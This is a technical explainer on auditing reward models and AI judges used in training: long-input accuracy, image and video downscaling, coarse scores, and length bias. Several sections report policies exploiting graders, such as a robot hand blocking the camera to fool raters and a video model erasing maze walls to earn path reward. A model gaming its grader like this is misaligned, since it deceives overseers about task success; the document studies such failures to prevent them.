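*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reran part of Long-RewardBench in late 2026, with up to 60 pairs at each length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. It mainly studies decision models, which are very cheap judges because they return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Jev is a commercial decision model, and Kev-4B is a small open one with 4 billion parameters.

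Kev-4B can't accept more than 65,536 tokens, so the table covers only the 216 pairs that fitted. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
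| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |
| d1-ultra | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 chose the better answer in 81% of pairs on average, and its accuracy didn't decline steadily as the input got longer, so length doesn't seem to be the main reason for its errors. The breakdown that Tang and colleagues found in 2025 was therefore a weakness of the judges they tested, and a newer judge may not have the same limit.

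Kev-4B did almost as well as GPT-5.6 at 4,000 tokens, and the difference was not statistically significant. At 8,000 tokens it was 25 points behind.

The 64,000-token column has too few pairs to support much of a conclusion. The full sample had only 17 pairs at that length, and Kev-4B could accept 9 of them. It chose correctly on four of those nine (44.4%), which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 14% to 79%. GPT-5.6 got eight of the nine right.

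The zero for d1-ultra, another decision model, has a different cause. Its context window is 32,000 tokens, so the service rejected the longer pairs, and Subramanian counted those as mistakes. Over the full sample of 243 pairs, d1-ultra answered 62% and was right on 73.8% of those, for an overall score of 45.9%. Clef-flash had both problems. The service rejected 72 of its 243 pairs, and the model was right on only 43.9% of the rest.

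### Small graders in training runs

Training can require hundreds of thousands of grading calls, so a small grader can save a lot of money. Subramanian puts the cost of 1,000 judgments on a benchmark of short answers at $0.09 for Kev-4B and $3.29 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. At those rates, grading a run with 1,000 updates and 512 judgments per update would cost about $46 with Kev-4B and about $1,680 with GPT-5.6.

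The danger is that a team tests the small grader on short outputs, finds that it matches the expensive one, and then uses it on outputs that are twice as long. Suppose the winner of each comparison gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. If the grader picks the better output with probability p, the better output's average lead is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

At 4,000 tokens, Kev-4B's accuracy is 78% and the lead is 0.56. At 16,000 tokens, its accuracy is 56% and the lead is 0.12, so almost four-fifths of the useful signal is gone. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, a group that the grader scored almost at random still changes the policy about as much as a group it scored well.

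If the errors are random, more comparisons will average them out, but will also use up some of the savings. More comparisons won't correct a systematic error. If a grader favors unnecessary tool calls, for example, every update will push the policy towards them, and a larger batch will only make that push more consistent.

In a related setting, Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in a test of tool use, then had a judge choose one. Random choice scored 49.3, and a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters scored 49.4. The strongest judge in the comparison scored 55.1, and always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have scored 61.5. The small judge was no better than random choice, so paying for it would have wasted money even at a very low price per call.

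A small grader can still score inputs up to the length where its Δ stops being close to a larger judge's. The sweep shows where that limit is, and the training code can send anything longer to the larger judge. For Kev-4B, Subramanian's results suggest this limit is between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens on this kind of task. Inputs that the small grader rejects should also go to the larger judge.

The team should log both the share of outputs above the measured limit and the share that the software truncates. Once most outputs go to the larger judge, the small grader no longer saves much money.

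## Check images, video and score scales for lost detail

Graders of images and video usually see a reduced copy. Nothing looks missing from a shrunken picture or a handful of frames, so an auditor has to inspect the pixels and frames that the software delivers to the grader.

### Pixels and frames

Suppose an image generator makes pictures of 1024×1024 pixels and the grading software shrinks them to 224×224. The grader receives

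224² / 1024² = 50,176 / 1,048,576 ≈ 4.8%

of the original number of pixels. Large shapes survive this well, but lettering 24 pixels high becomes about 5 pixels high, and a crack 4 pixels wide becomes narrower than a single pixel.

These sizes are realistic. CLIP, a widely used image encoder, takes 224×224 images in its standard versions. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists two popular reward models, HPSv2 and PickScore, as fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Other encoders accept larger images, so the auditor should read the size from the preprocessing code of the exact release. That code may crop images as well as shrink them. Cropping a 1920×1080 image to its central square removes 44% of it, which matters for wide pictures and computer-use agents' screenshots.

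A grader can also miss detail in a video because it sees only some of the frames. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, and a grader that samples 2 per second receives 10 of them. If the software also shrinks each frame as above, the grader gets about 0.4% of the clip's pixels. In *Thinking with Frames*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2026) give 2 frames per second as an example of the low frame rates existing video reward models use, and warn that such models miss faults confined to single frames. When the grader receives one frame in twelve, it has an 8% chance of seeing a one-frame fault and a 50% chance of seeing one that lasts a quarter of a second. If the sampler always starts at the first frame, it skips the same 110 frame positions in every such clip.

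Sampling frames from a video can hide some faults completely. Replacing every second frame of a smooth clip with a copy of the frame before it makes the motion stutter. But a sampler that takes frames 0, 12, 24 and so on picks only unchanged frames, so the original and the edited clip get the same reward.

The simplest check is to save the grader's resized frames as ordinary images and show them to people. If people can't find a known fault in the resized frames, the resizing probably removed it. If they find it easily but the grader doesn't, the problem is in the grader.

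### When more frames help

Counting repeated movements is a good test of frame rate because the right answer is known and sampling too few frames can miss whole repetitions. *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushupBench, a set of 446 exercise clips averaging 36.7 seconds. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to count the repetitions at four sampling rates.

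| Frames per second | Exactly right | Average error (repetitions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 36.8% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 40.5% | 3.5 |

Going from 1 to 2 frames per second more than doubled the share of exact counts. A standard result in signal processing explains the increase. Registering each repetition takes at least two frames, and more clips meet that threshold at the higher rate.

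The last two rows of the table, where the scores level off, are harder to interpret. The researchers' main evaluation, which reports the same 42.1%, capped the input at 112 frames and spread those evenly over longer videos. At 5 frames per second, the cap takes effect after 22.4 seconds, and the shortest clip is about 22 seconds long. An average clip therefore got about 3 frames per second. If the same cap applied at a requested rate of 10 frames per second, almost every clip would have supplied the same frames at both settings, and the last two rows would differ only by chance. An auditor should log the number of frames delivered, since the actual rate can differ greatly from the requested one.

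Giving a grader more frames doesn't fix every weakness. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders preferred generated videos to copies edited in one known way. One edit held frames to create a stutter, and another cut the clip into six segments and rearranged them. The general-purpose models prompted as judges normally received eight frames.

When the researchers increased the input from 4 to 48 frames, VideoReward, a reward model for generated video, improved its accuracy on the stuttering clips from about 58% to 82%. On the rearranged clips, its accuracy rose from about 49%, which is chance, to 66%. GPT-4.1 gained 19 points on the stuttering clips but lost almost 7 on the rearranged ones. People were right about all the rearranged clips they judged.

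Missing frames can explain much of the trouble with the stutter, but they don't explain the trouble with the rearranged clips well, because even a few frames can show that the order is wrong. Li, He and colleagues trained two reward models with VideoReward's architecture on edited pairs, and the models then reached 85% and 90% on rearranged clips, which supports this reading.

### The robot hand and the lettering

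The best-known case of a policy exploiting what a grader can't see is from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people to choose between short video clips. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the raters as if it had succeeded. OpenAI added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

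The missing detail there was depth. A sharper video from the same camera would not have helped the raters, but a second camera angle would have exposed the trick. A diagnosis of lost detail is therefore too vague until the auditor can name the detail and show that restoring it changes the verdict.

Lettering in generated images is a more recent and less clear-cut case. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.1 to put requested words into its pictures, using a reward from an optical character recognition (OCR) program, which reads text in images. Under Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, the lettering grew larger, thicker and straighter. It crowded out the rest of the scene, and in one example a giant banner replaced the map entirely.

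The researchers asked 21 people to compare 20 sets of images.

| Model | OCR score | Share of votes for best quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained longer | 0.95 | 8.1% |

The remaining votes were ties. On text accuracy, 83% of votes were ties between the trained models. So the gain from 0.87 to 0.95 made little noticeable difference to the text, and it came with much worse pictures.

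The OCR program had trouble reading some correct text. It gave 0.50 to an image whose slanted words looked correct to a human reader, and 1.0 to a Flow-GRPO image with large, upright words. Scores like these can reward a model for changing the lettering. But nobody has shown that shrinking the image caused the error, and an OCR program can also fail on slanted text at full resolution. A team could test this by enlarging the slanted words before grading and checking whether the score rises.

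Even a perfect reader would have given no reward for the map, because the reward covered only the words. Better resolution doesn't solve this, because it is the same omitted-attribute problem as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation feed example.

The grader's limits can't fully explain the giant lettering, because the training method also mattered. GDRO, the researchers' own method, trained on the same reward and reached the same OCR score as Flow-GRPO, 0.87, without the giant lettering. GDRO learns from images that the original model generated in advance, whereas Flow-GRPO keeps generating and scoring new ones. This may have created more opportunity for Flow-GRPO training to favor bigger letters because they score better.

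### Motion and the altered maze

A grader that scores a single frame has no information about movement. In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator with ImageReward, a reward model for still images. Applying it to randomly chosen frames reduced measured motion by more than 10 percentage points, while applying it only to the last frame preserved more of the motion.

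Zhang and colleagues believe that ImageReward favours static visual features because it can't register continuity between frames. That is plausible, and would explain why training didn't protect the motion, but not why scoring random frames removed more of it than scoring the last frame. Neither grader could detect motion. One possibility is that a still scene is an easier way for the generator to make every frame look good, while scoring only the last frame still allows movement in the earlier ones.

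A stronger test comes from video editing, where a tool might have to change someone's coat without stopping them from walking. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took real edits and made versions with less motion by repeating frames or freezing the clip. A reward that combined several common measures scored one of these degraded versions highest in 97% of cases. People preferred the original edit to the least degraded version in 96% of votes.

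Fine-tuning the UniVideo editor on the combined reward reduced motion by 61%, while the match between video and text improved. (On a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, motion rose by 19% under the same reward, so the outcome depends on the policy as well.)

One component of the reward measured how similar neighbouring frames were, so a frozen clip scored perfectly on it. In a further experiment, removing that component reduced the 97% to 62%. A large part of the failure therefore came from what was being rewarded, because the component registered the loss of motion but scored it as an improvement.

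The researchers also examined their own reward model, which had no such component. They trained a simple classifier on its internal features to tell original clips from degraded ones. The classifier was 96% accurate on frozen clips but 53%, about chance, on the milder versions. Further training on examples of the fault left the reward model at 47% on the mildest version. When the researchers added the pixel differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input, the model reached 100%. Since training alone hadn't been enough, the model had probably lacked the information in a usable form. If the extra input also included frames that the ordinary input skipped, part of the improvement came from seeing more of the video.

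With the new reward, UniVideo's motion changed by only 1%. But the extra input wasn't enough by itself. Without training examples of fake motion, which the researchers made by randomly jittering each frame, the reward model preferred the real clip to the jittered one only 53% of the time, so a policy could have learned to shake the picture.

In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a different way to exploit a grader. They trained a video model to show a ball travelling through a maze. A program tracked the ball and compared its path with the correct one. The model could get a high path score by changing the maze in later frames, for example by removing walls. The paper mentions this in one sentence and doesn't say how often it happened.

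Low resolution wasn't the problem. The tracker had all the frames, but it passed only the ball's position to the scoring rule, so the walls were outside the grader's view in the same way as text after a cut. Liu and colleagues added a term that compares the background of sampled frames with the first frame:

reward = 0.3 × exact path + 0.5 × share of path correct + 0.2 × maze unchanged.

The last term measures the share of background pixels that stay the same. If a missing wall covers 1% of the background in every sampled frame, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. If removing that wall turns a half-correct path into a perfect one, the path terms rise from 0.25 to 0.80, a gain of 0.55. The penalty is far too small to offset that gain, although it can still determine which of two videos with equal path scores gets the higher reward. After training with the full reward, the score for keeping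 the maze unchanged rose from 91% to 94% on regular mazes but fell from 94% to 73% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers say the Sokoban result needs more investigation.

### Coarse scores and ties

A grader can receive every pixel and still lose detail when it converts its judgment into a score. Suppose it would give four images 0.86, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.71 on a fine scale. The table shows the GRPO advantages computed from the rounded scores.

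| Image | Fine score | Advantage, fine scale | Advantage, steps of 0.1 | Advantage, steps of 0.5 | Advantage, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | +1.04 | +1.41 | +0.58 | 0 |
| B | 0.84 | +0.69 | 0 | +0.58 | 0 |
| C | 0.79 | −0.17 | 0 | +0.58 | 0 |
| D | 0.71 | −1.55 | −1.41 | −1.73 | 0 |

With steps of 0.5, the policy learns to avoid D but nothing from the differences between A, B and C. If C has a mangled hand and A doesn't, training reinforces both equally. With a pass mark of 0.5, all four images pass, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Groups in which every output passes become common as a policy improves. If each output independently passes with probability 0.9, every output in a group of eight passes 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

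The effect on behaviour can be easy to see. Liu and colleagues rewarded their maze model only for reaching the goal, so every successful route earned the same reward, and the model learned to take long detours to the goal.

Reward models differ greatly in how often they give tied scores. On the edited videos in *IsoVRBench*, the tie rate ranged from almost zero to 61%. LiFT, which had the highest rate, produced only ten distinct scores and gave 40% of clips a score of 0.9. How ties are counted also affects published rankings. VisionReward ranked seventh of the nine reward models when Li, He and colleagues counted ties as errors, and second when they left ties out.

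However, a tie doesn't prove that the scale is too coarse. Hong, Kao and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but one had a visible fault, such as a distorted object or a duplicated limb. A good reward should give the clean image a higher score.

| Reward | Clean image preferred | Tie | Faulty image preferred | Correct when not tied |
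|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDino, an object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 78.0% |
| ORM, a prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 73.6% |
| UnifiedReward, a general quality model | 86 | 92 | 24 | 78.2% |
| HPS, a human-preference model | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80.5% |

GDino and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. In one example, both images showed the requested shoes and chair, and ORM gave each the maximum of 1.0. Adding decimal places wouldn't make ORM penalise a deformed chair, because its job is to check whether an image matches its prompt.

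HPS never gave tied scores, but it scored the faulty image higher almost half the time. This can be worse than a tie, because GRPO updates the policy just as strongly on near-random scores as on accurate ones.

Hong and colleagues added their own reward, ArtifactReward. They asked a general vision-language model whether each image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of "no" as the score. It got 161 pairs right, so the model could detect the fault in most pairs when asked about it. Adding ArtifactReward to ORM in training raised a realism score from 0.475 to 0.560, and adding it to GDino raised the score from 0.410 to 0.555.

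When a clean image and a flawed one get the same score, an auditor should first recover the scores before rounding. If the unrounded scores reliably favour the clean image, the scale is too coarse. If they don't, the auditor can ask the same model directly about the flaw. If the model answers correctly, the original question didn't cover the flaw. If it answers incorrectly, the auditor should check the pixels again for lost detail.

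A finer scale can also reward a model for repeating one common answer. Li, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to count workout repetitions and compared an all-or-nothing reward with one that gave partial credit for near misses. Partial credit let the model learn from wrong answers and produced counts that followed the true numbers most closely. But a model that always answered "10" would have earned an average of 0.65 under partial credit, against 0.11 under the strict reward, because many sets have about ten repetitions. The model did collapse towards that answer for a time during training.

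### Stripes, and how to separate the causes

Strange-looking outputs can have causes other than a grader that couldn't see the fault. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied image generators whose pictures developed horizontal and vertical stripes during training, and traced the damage to the optimiser.

GRPO normally limits how far one update can move the policy. It computes the ratio r between the probability of a sampled step under the updated policy and its probability under the old one, and stops reinforcing a good sample once r exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. Image generators of this kind work by removing noise in many small steps, and for them the average of log r is

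−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δt),

where Δμ is the change in the predicted step, σ the noise level and Δt the step length. This is negative whenever the policy has changed, so r is usually too low to reach the upper limit. In the runs that Wang, Liang and colleagues measured, the limit never took effect on the high side. The policy could make overconfident updates towards whatever had scored well.

They recentred the ratio and balanced the updates across steps, but did not change the grader. In FLUX.1 runs that rewarded correct objects and layout, the training score barely changed, from 0.80 before the correction to 0.81 after. The average of three image-quality scores, scaled so that the untrained model scores 1, rose from 0.88 to 1.02. Two of those scores came from HPSv2 and ImageReward, which may also miss faults, but human raters preferred the corrected images too. The corrected runs also used a lower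 learning rate, which may explain some of the improvement.

GDRO provides a second example. When Wang, Chen and colleagues halved the setting that keeps the policy close to the original model, the OCR score reached 0.85 within 100 steps, but the images filled with stripes.

The optimiser produced the stripes, and the reward didn't penalise them. Wang, Liang and colleagues accept that their correction can't remove problems caused by the reward model. A full diagnosis has to test the grader and the optimiser separately, starting with the grader because those tests need no new policy training.

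| Change one thing | What an improvement would indicate |
|---|---|
| Give the same grader the full-size image or every frame | The reduction removed necessary detail |
| Keep the input and ask the grader directly about the fault | The grader could detect it, but the original question left it out |
| Keep the input and retrain the grader on pairs that differ only in the fault | The detail was there, but the grader hadn't learned to use it |
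| Keep the grader and change only the optimiser | The optimiser contributed to the fault |

The tests in the first three rows measure how well the grader can tell a clean copy from a faulty copy of the same item. The last row requires training runs, which the team should compare at equal training reward. Otherwise, a gentler optimiser may look safer only because it has made less progress.

To find the cause of the giant lettering, a team could train with two versions of the OCR reward and two optimisers. One reward would use the normal image, and the other would use enlarged crops of the text. The optimisers would be Flow-GRPO and a version of it with the corrected ratio. Running each combination three times would make 12 runs. The team would stop each run at an OCR score of 0.87 and measure the area covered by lettering, which none of the rewards includes. If the lettering stays small only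 with the enlarged crops, the OCR model's difficulty with small text made it grow. If it stays small only with the corrected optimiser, the optimiser's updates were the main problem. If it grows in all four combinations, the next experiment should add a reward for the rest of the picture.

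## Separate a taste for length from a limit on reading

When a policy's reports grow longer during training, the grader may be rewarding length itself (length bias), or it may be missing flaws in the extra pages. Even a grader that reads every word can have a length bias. Raising that grader's reading limit won't remove the bias and can make the outputs even longer.

### How preference data produces length bias

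Reward models pick up length bias from the choices they learn to predict. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three datasets. It was longer 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, which has human labels, 59.6% in a set based on Stack Exchange upvotes, and 63.1% in RLCD, which has synthetic labels. These imbalances are mild, and some of the extra length is probably useful detail. But the WebGPT reward model learned to rely heavily on length. Its scores for eight answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, although it agreed with the human choices only 61.5% of the time.

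The researchers then trained policies on these reward models with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted the answers from before and after training into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band. Within the bands, 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

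They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. LLM annotators made these comparisons and may favour length themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, even though those answers were longer.

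Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found similar growth in a chat model, whose average output became 34% longer when it was trained with an ordinary reward model. They describe length as a confounder. It tends to accompany the qualities people want, and it is easier for a network to learn than those qualities.

### The bias can run either way

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data, and some reward models now have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a right answer (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words). They then had a language model rewrite each right answer at greater length, averaging 477 words. A grader without length bias would choose the right answer equally often whether it was the original or the longer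 version.

| Reward model | Right answer chosen, short form | Right answer chosen, long form | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two answers were about equally long. The four newer models usually identified the right answer, but did worse when it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues believe this can overcorrect.

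The maths result doesn't carry over to everything these models grade. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, all five models' scores still rose with answer length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. This may be because the longer answers there are better. A team has to measure length bias on its own task, using pairs of answers where it knows which one is better.

LLM judges also vary in how strongly they prefer longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares their preference with that of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini's was 11.3 points stronger and Llama-3.3-70B's was 9.9 points stronger, while those of Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini were about two points weaker. People aren't a neutral standard, because they have a length bias too. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, it was 12.9% for people and 17.3% for LLM judges.

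### Does length stand in for reading?

Length bias might itself result from limited capacity. A grader that can't check the content still has to produce a score, and length is an easy basis for one.

A simple model makes this idea testable. Let k be the share of pairs in which the grader can identify the better answer from its content. In the remaining pairs, it picks the longer answer with probability q. Its accuracy is then

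- k + (1 − k)q when the better answer is longer;
- k + (1 − k)(1 − q) when the better answer is shorter.

The gap between the two is (1 − k)(2q − 1). If q is 0.7 and k falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the gap grows from 8 points to 24, even though the grader's fallback habit stays the same. So if the idea is right, graders should rely more on length as tasks get harder, and as inputs get larger wherever size makes checking harder.

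Some evidence supports the prediction about difficulty. DeBERTa couldn't judge the maths and relied on length. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models were close to undecided on most training pairs, and that the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. Vision-language models may fall back on a similar cue when they act as judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that they favour the answer that looks more informative. Their accuracy was above 65% when this cue was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than chance when it was misleading in half.

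Other results suggest that poorer reading doesn't always lead to more reliance on length. The two judges that favoured length less than people did were small models, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama favoured it more. The reward model for RLCD was more accurate than the one for Stack Exchange (80% against 70%), but its scores followed length more closely. Shen and colleagues trained a small reward model on inputs with random noise added, which blurs the meaning of a text but leaves its length intact. The outputs of a policy trained on that model alone grew 33% longer, compared with 34% under the ordinary reward model.

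The strongest evidence against a general capacity explanation comes from AllenAI-Llama-8B. Its 81.2% accuracy on answers of similar length implies a k of about 0.62. Its accuracy fell to 56.2% when the right answer was long, but the fallback model predicts at least 62% unless AllenAI-Llama-8B also reads long answers less well. Fein and colleagues averaged its activations separately for long and short right answers, and removed the difference between the two averages from each activation before the model computed a score. This raised accuracy on the long answers to 75.5%. The model had therefore retained most of the information it needed, but a penalty on verbosity had overridden it.

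The same operation on DeBERTa reduced its accuracy on long right answers from 83.7% to 46.6%. Without the length cue, it had no useful information about which answer was right, because correcting a length bias doesn't teach a grader to check the content.

There is much less evidence on input size. Answers in the three 2023 datasets averaged between 45 and 236 tokens, so a reading limit can't have caused the bias there. Longer outputs may not always be harder to judge, either. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell with length on three of six datasets and had no consistent downward trend on the others.

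A reading limit can also look like a taste for length when a judge misses more of the errors in a longer text. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic scoring for translations, cites a finding that LLM evaluators mark fewer errors in longer inputs. Suppose a judge deducts a point for each error it finds. It finds 4 of the 5 errors in a short report and 3 of the 10 errors in a report twice as long. The longer report scores higher, although the judge gives no credit for length.

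A team could test the fallback idea directly by placing the same pairs of answers after source documents of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, with the better answer longer in half of the pairs. In the simple model, the mean of the grader's accuracies when the better answer is longer and when it is shorter is (1 + k)/2, so the team can calculate k and q at each size from the mean and the gap between the two accuracies. If k falls and the gap grows while q stays about the same, the grader is falling back on length. A gap that is already large at 4,000 tokens and doesn't grow suggests a fixed taste for length.

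### Growth up to the edge of the window

A judge can favor length and also read only part of a report. Suppose it reads only the first 2,000 tokens, and 1,200 tokens are enough to do the task well. For every 100 tokens it reads, the judge adds 0.5 points if they are useful and subtracts 0.1 if they are padding. Its length bias adds another 0.2 points either way. A program may also subtract a penalty for every 100 tokens the policy writes, including those the judge doesn't read.

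| Report length (tokens) | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty of 0.05 | Reward, penalty of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 1,200 | 8.4 | 7.8 | **6.6** |
| 1,500 | 8.7 | 7.95 | 6.45 |
| 2,000 | **9.2** | **8.2** | 6.2 |
| 3,000 | **9.2** | 7.7 | 4.7 |

Without a penalty, each 100 tokens of padding adds 0.1 points until the report reaches 2,000 tokens, the end of the grader's window. The reward therefore encourages padding up to that length, but a 3,000-token report scores the same as a 2,000-token one.

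With the small penalty, writing past the grader's reading limit lowers the reward, but the best length is still 2,000 tokens. Once the penalty exceeds 0.1, the best length drops to 1,200. A team that raises the penalty gradually might see length barely change and then fall sharply, though noise and the KL penalty would smooth the change in a real run. A penalty above 0.7 would outweigh the reward for even useful content.

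An output cap has a different effect. With a cap of 1,500 tokens and no penalty, the best report fills the cap. A cap of 4,000 leaves the incentive to reach 2,000 in place. Singhal and colleagues may have seen the effect of a cap in their Stack Exchange experiment, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit. There was little room to gain reward by writing more, and other improvements accounted for a larger share of the gain than on the other datasets. (Technical questions may also depend less on length.)

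In this example, enlarging the judge's window would make the padding worse. If the judge could read 8,000 tokens, the highest-scoring report without a length penalty would be at least 8,000 tokens long. A team should measure the length bias before enlarging a grader's window.

An auditor can separate the two effects by adding harmless padding to a finished report, 200 tokens at a time, and plotting the score. In the example, the score rises until token 2,000 and then stays flat. A judge with the same window but no length bias would lower the score until token 2,000 and then hold it steady. If the score keeps changing past the supposed limit, the judge is still receiving the text or at least its length.

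A reward model's scores can level off as responses get longer even when the software hasn't cut any text. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, plotted a reward model's scores against response length. The scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases dipped. Responses that short fit easily into the model's context window. Comparing the captured grader input with the full response will show whether the software cut anything.

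### Corrections for length bias

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score. Huang and colleagues proposed a more flexible version that needs no retraining. It scores a large set of answers, fits a smooth curve of score against length, and subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score.

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this correction on five reward models, with 64 answers to each prompt. When they pooled the answers to all prompts from a chat benchmark, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlations were now mostly negative. The fitted curve had combined the effect of length with differences between prompts, since some prompts call for longer answers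 and also tend to get different scores. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so an auditor should measure the correlation within each group. The researchers ran the correction at one untuned setting, so a tuned version might do better, and they compared it with a method that some of them had developed.

ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, builds the correction into the reward model. Two output layers, called heads, share one network, and their combined score is trained to predict the human choices. Training also pushes one head to track length and the other, the quality head, to be uncorrelated with it. The developers then discard the length head and use the quality head as the reward. Shen and colleagues had earlier used two separate networks, training the main reward model alongside a small, noise-fed one meant to absorb the length bias. Only the main model graded the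 policy. Outputs grew by 14% instead of 34%, and human raters gave the new policy 57.5% of the points against one trained the ordinary way, with half a point for a tie.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use counterfactual pairs to correct the training data. They start with a pair in which the reward model scores a long answer A above an answer B.

1. They write several versions of the answers that keep the meaning but change the length, such as a version A′ that is about as long as B.
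2. They check how often the reward model's preference flips. If it flips in more than half of the comparisons, they classify the pair as length-biased.
3. They add the pair (A′, B) to the training data, with B marked as better.
4. They also write a version A″ that is as long as A but has worse content, and train the reward model to prefer A.

According to Kim and colleagues, this reduces length bias and makes outputs more concise. The third step is weaker when the problem is the grader's reading, because the new label depends on which answer the reward model scores higher once the lengths match. A model that can't judge the content, such as DeBERTa on maths, would supply labels close to random. The fourth step is safer because the edit determines which answer is better.

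Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, allows for a nonlinear length bias. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second network to predict its scores from response length alone. Finally, they train the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time, so that the small one can track the bias as it changes.

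The table shows their results for reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns give agreement with human choices. The last two describe policies they trained with DPO on each reward model's judgments. The win rate is against the starting model and is adjusted for GPT-4's own length bias.

| Method | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | Gap (points) | Policy's output (tokens) | Adjusted win rate |
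|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 | 254 | 58.6% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 20.8 | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 19.1 | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 | 174 | 62.2% |

Applying the fallback model to the first and last rows gives a k of 0.38 without correction and 0.39 with FiMi-RM, while q falls from 0.69 to 0.57. This calculation is rough because the two columns contain different pairs, but it suggests that FiMi-RM changed the fallback habit and barely changed the ability to judge content.

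A gap of zero may not be the right target because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, people often have good reason to prefer a more detailed answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length, or using two heads, more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. A test set should therefore include some questions that need a long answer.

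### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A correction that reduces length bias can still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and capping outputs at 256 tokens. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. They then tested the policies on general multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions without answer choices (TriviaQA).

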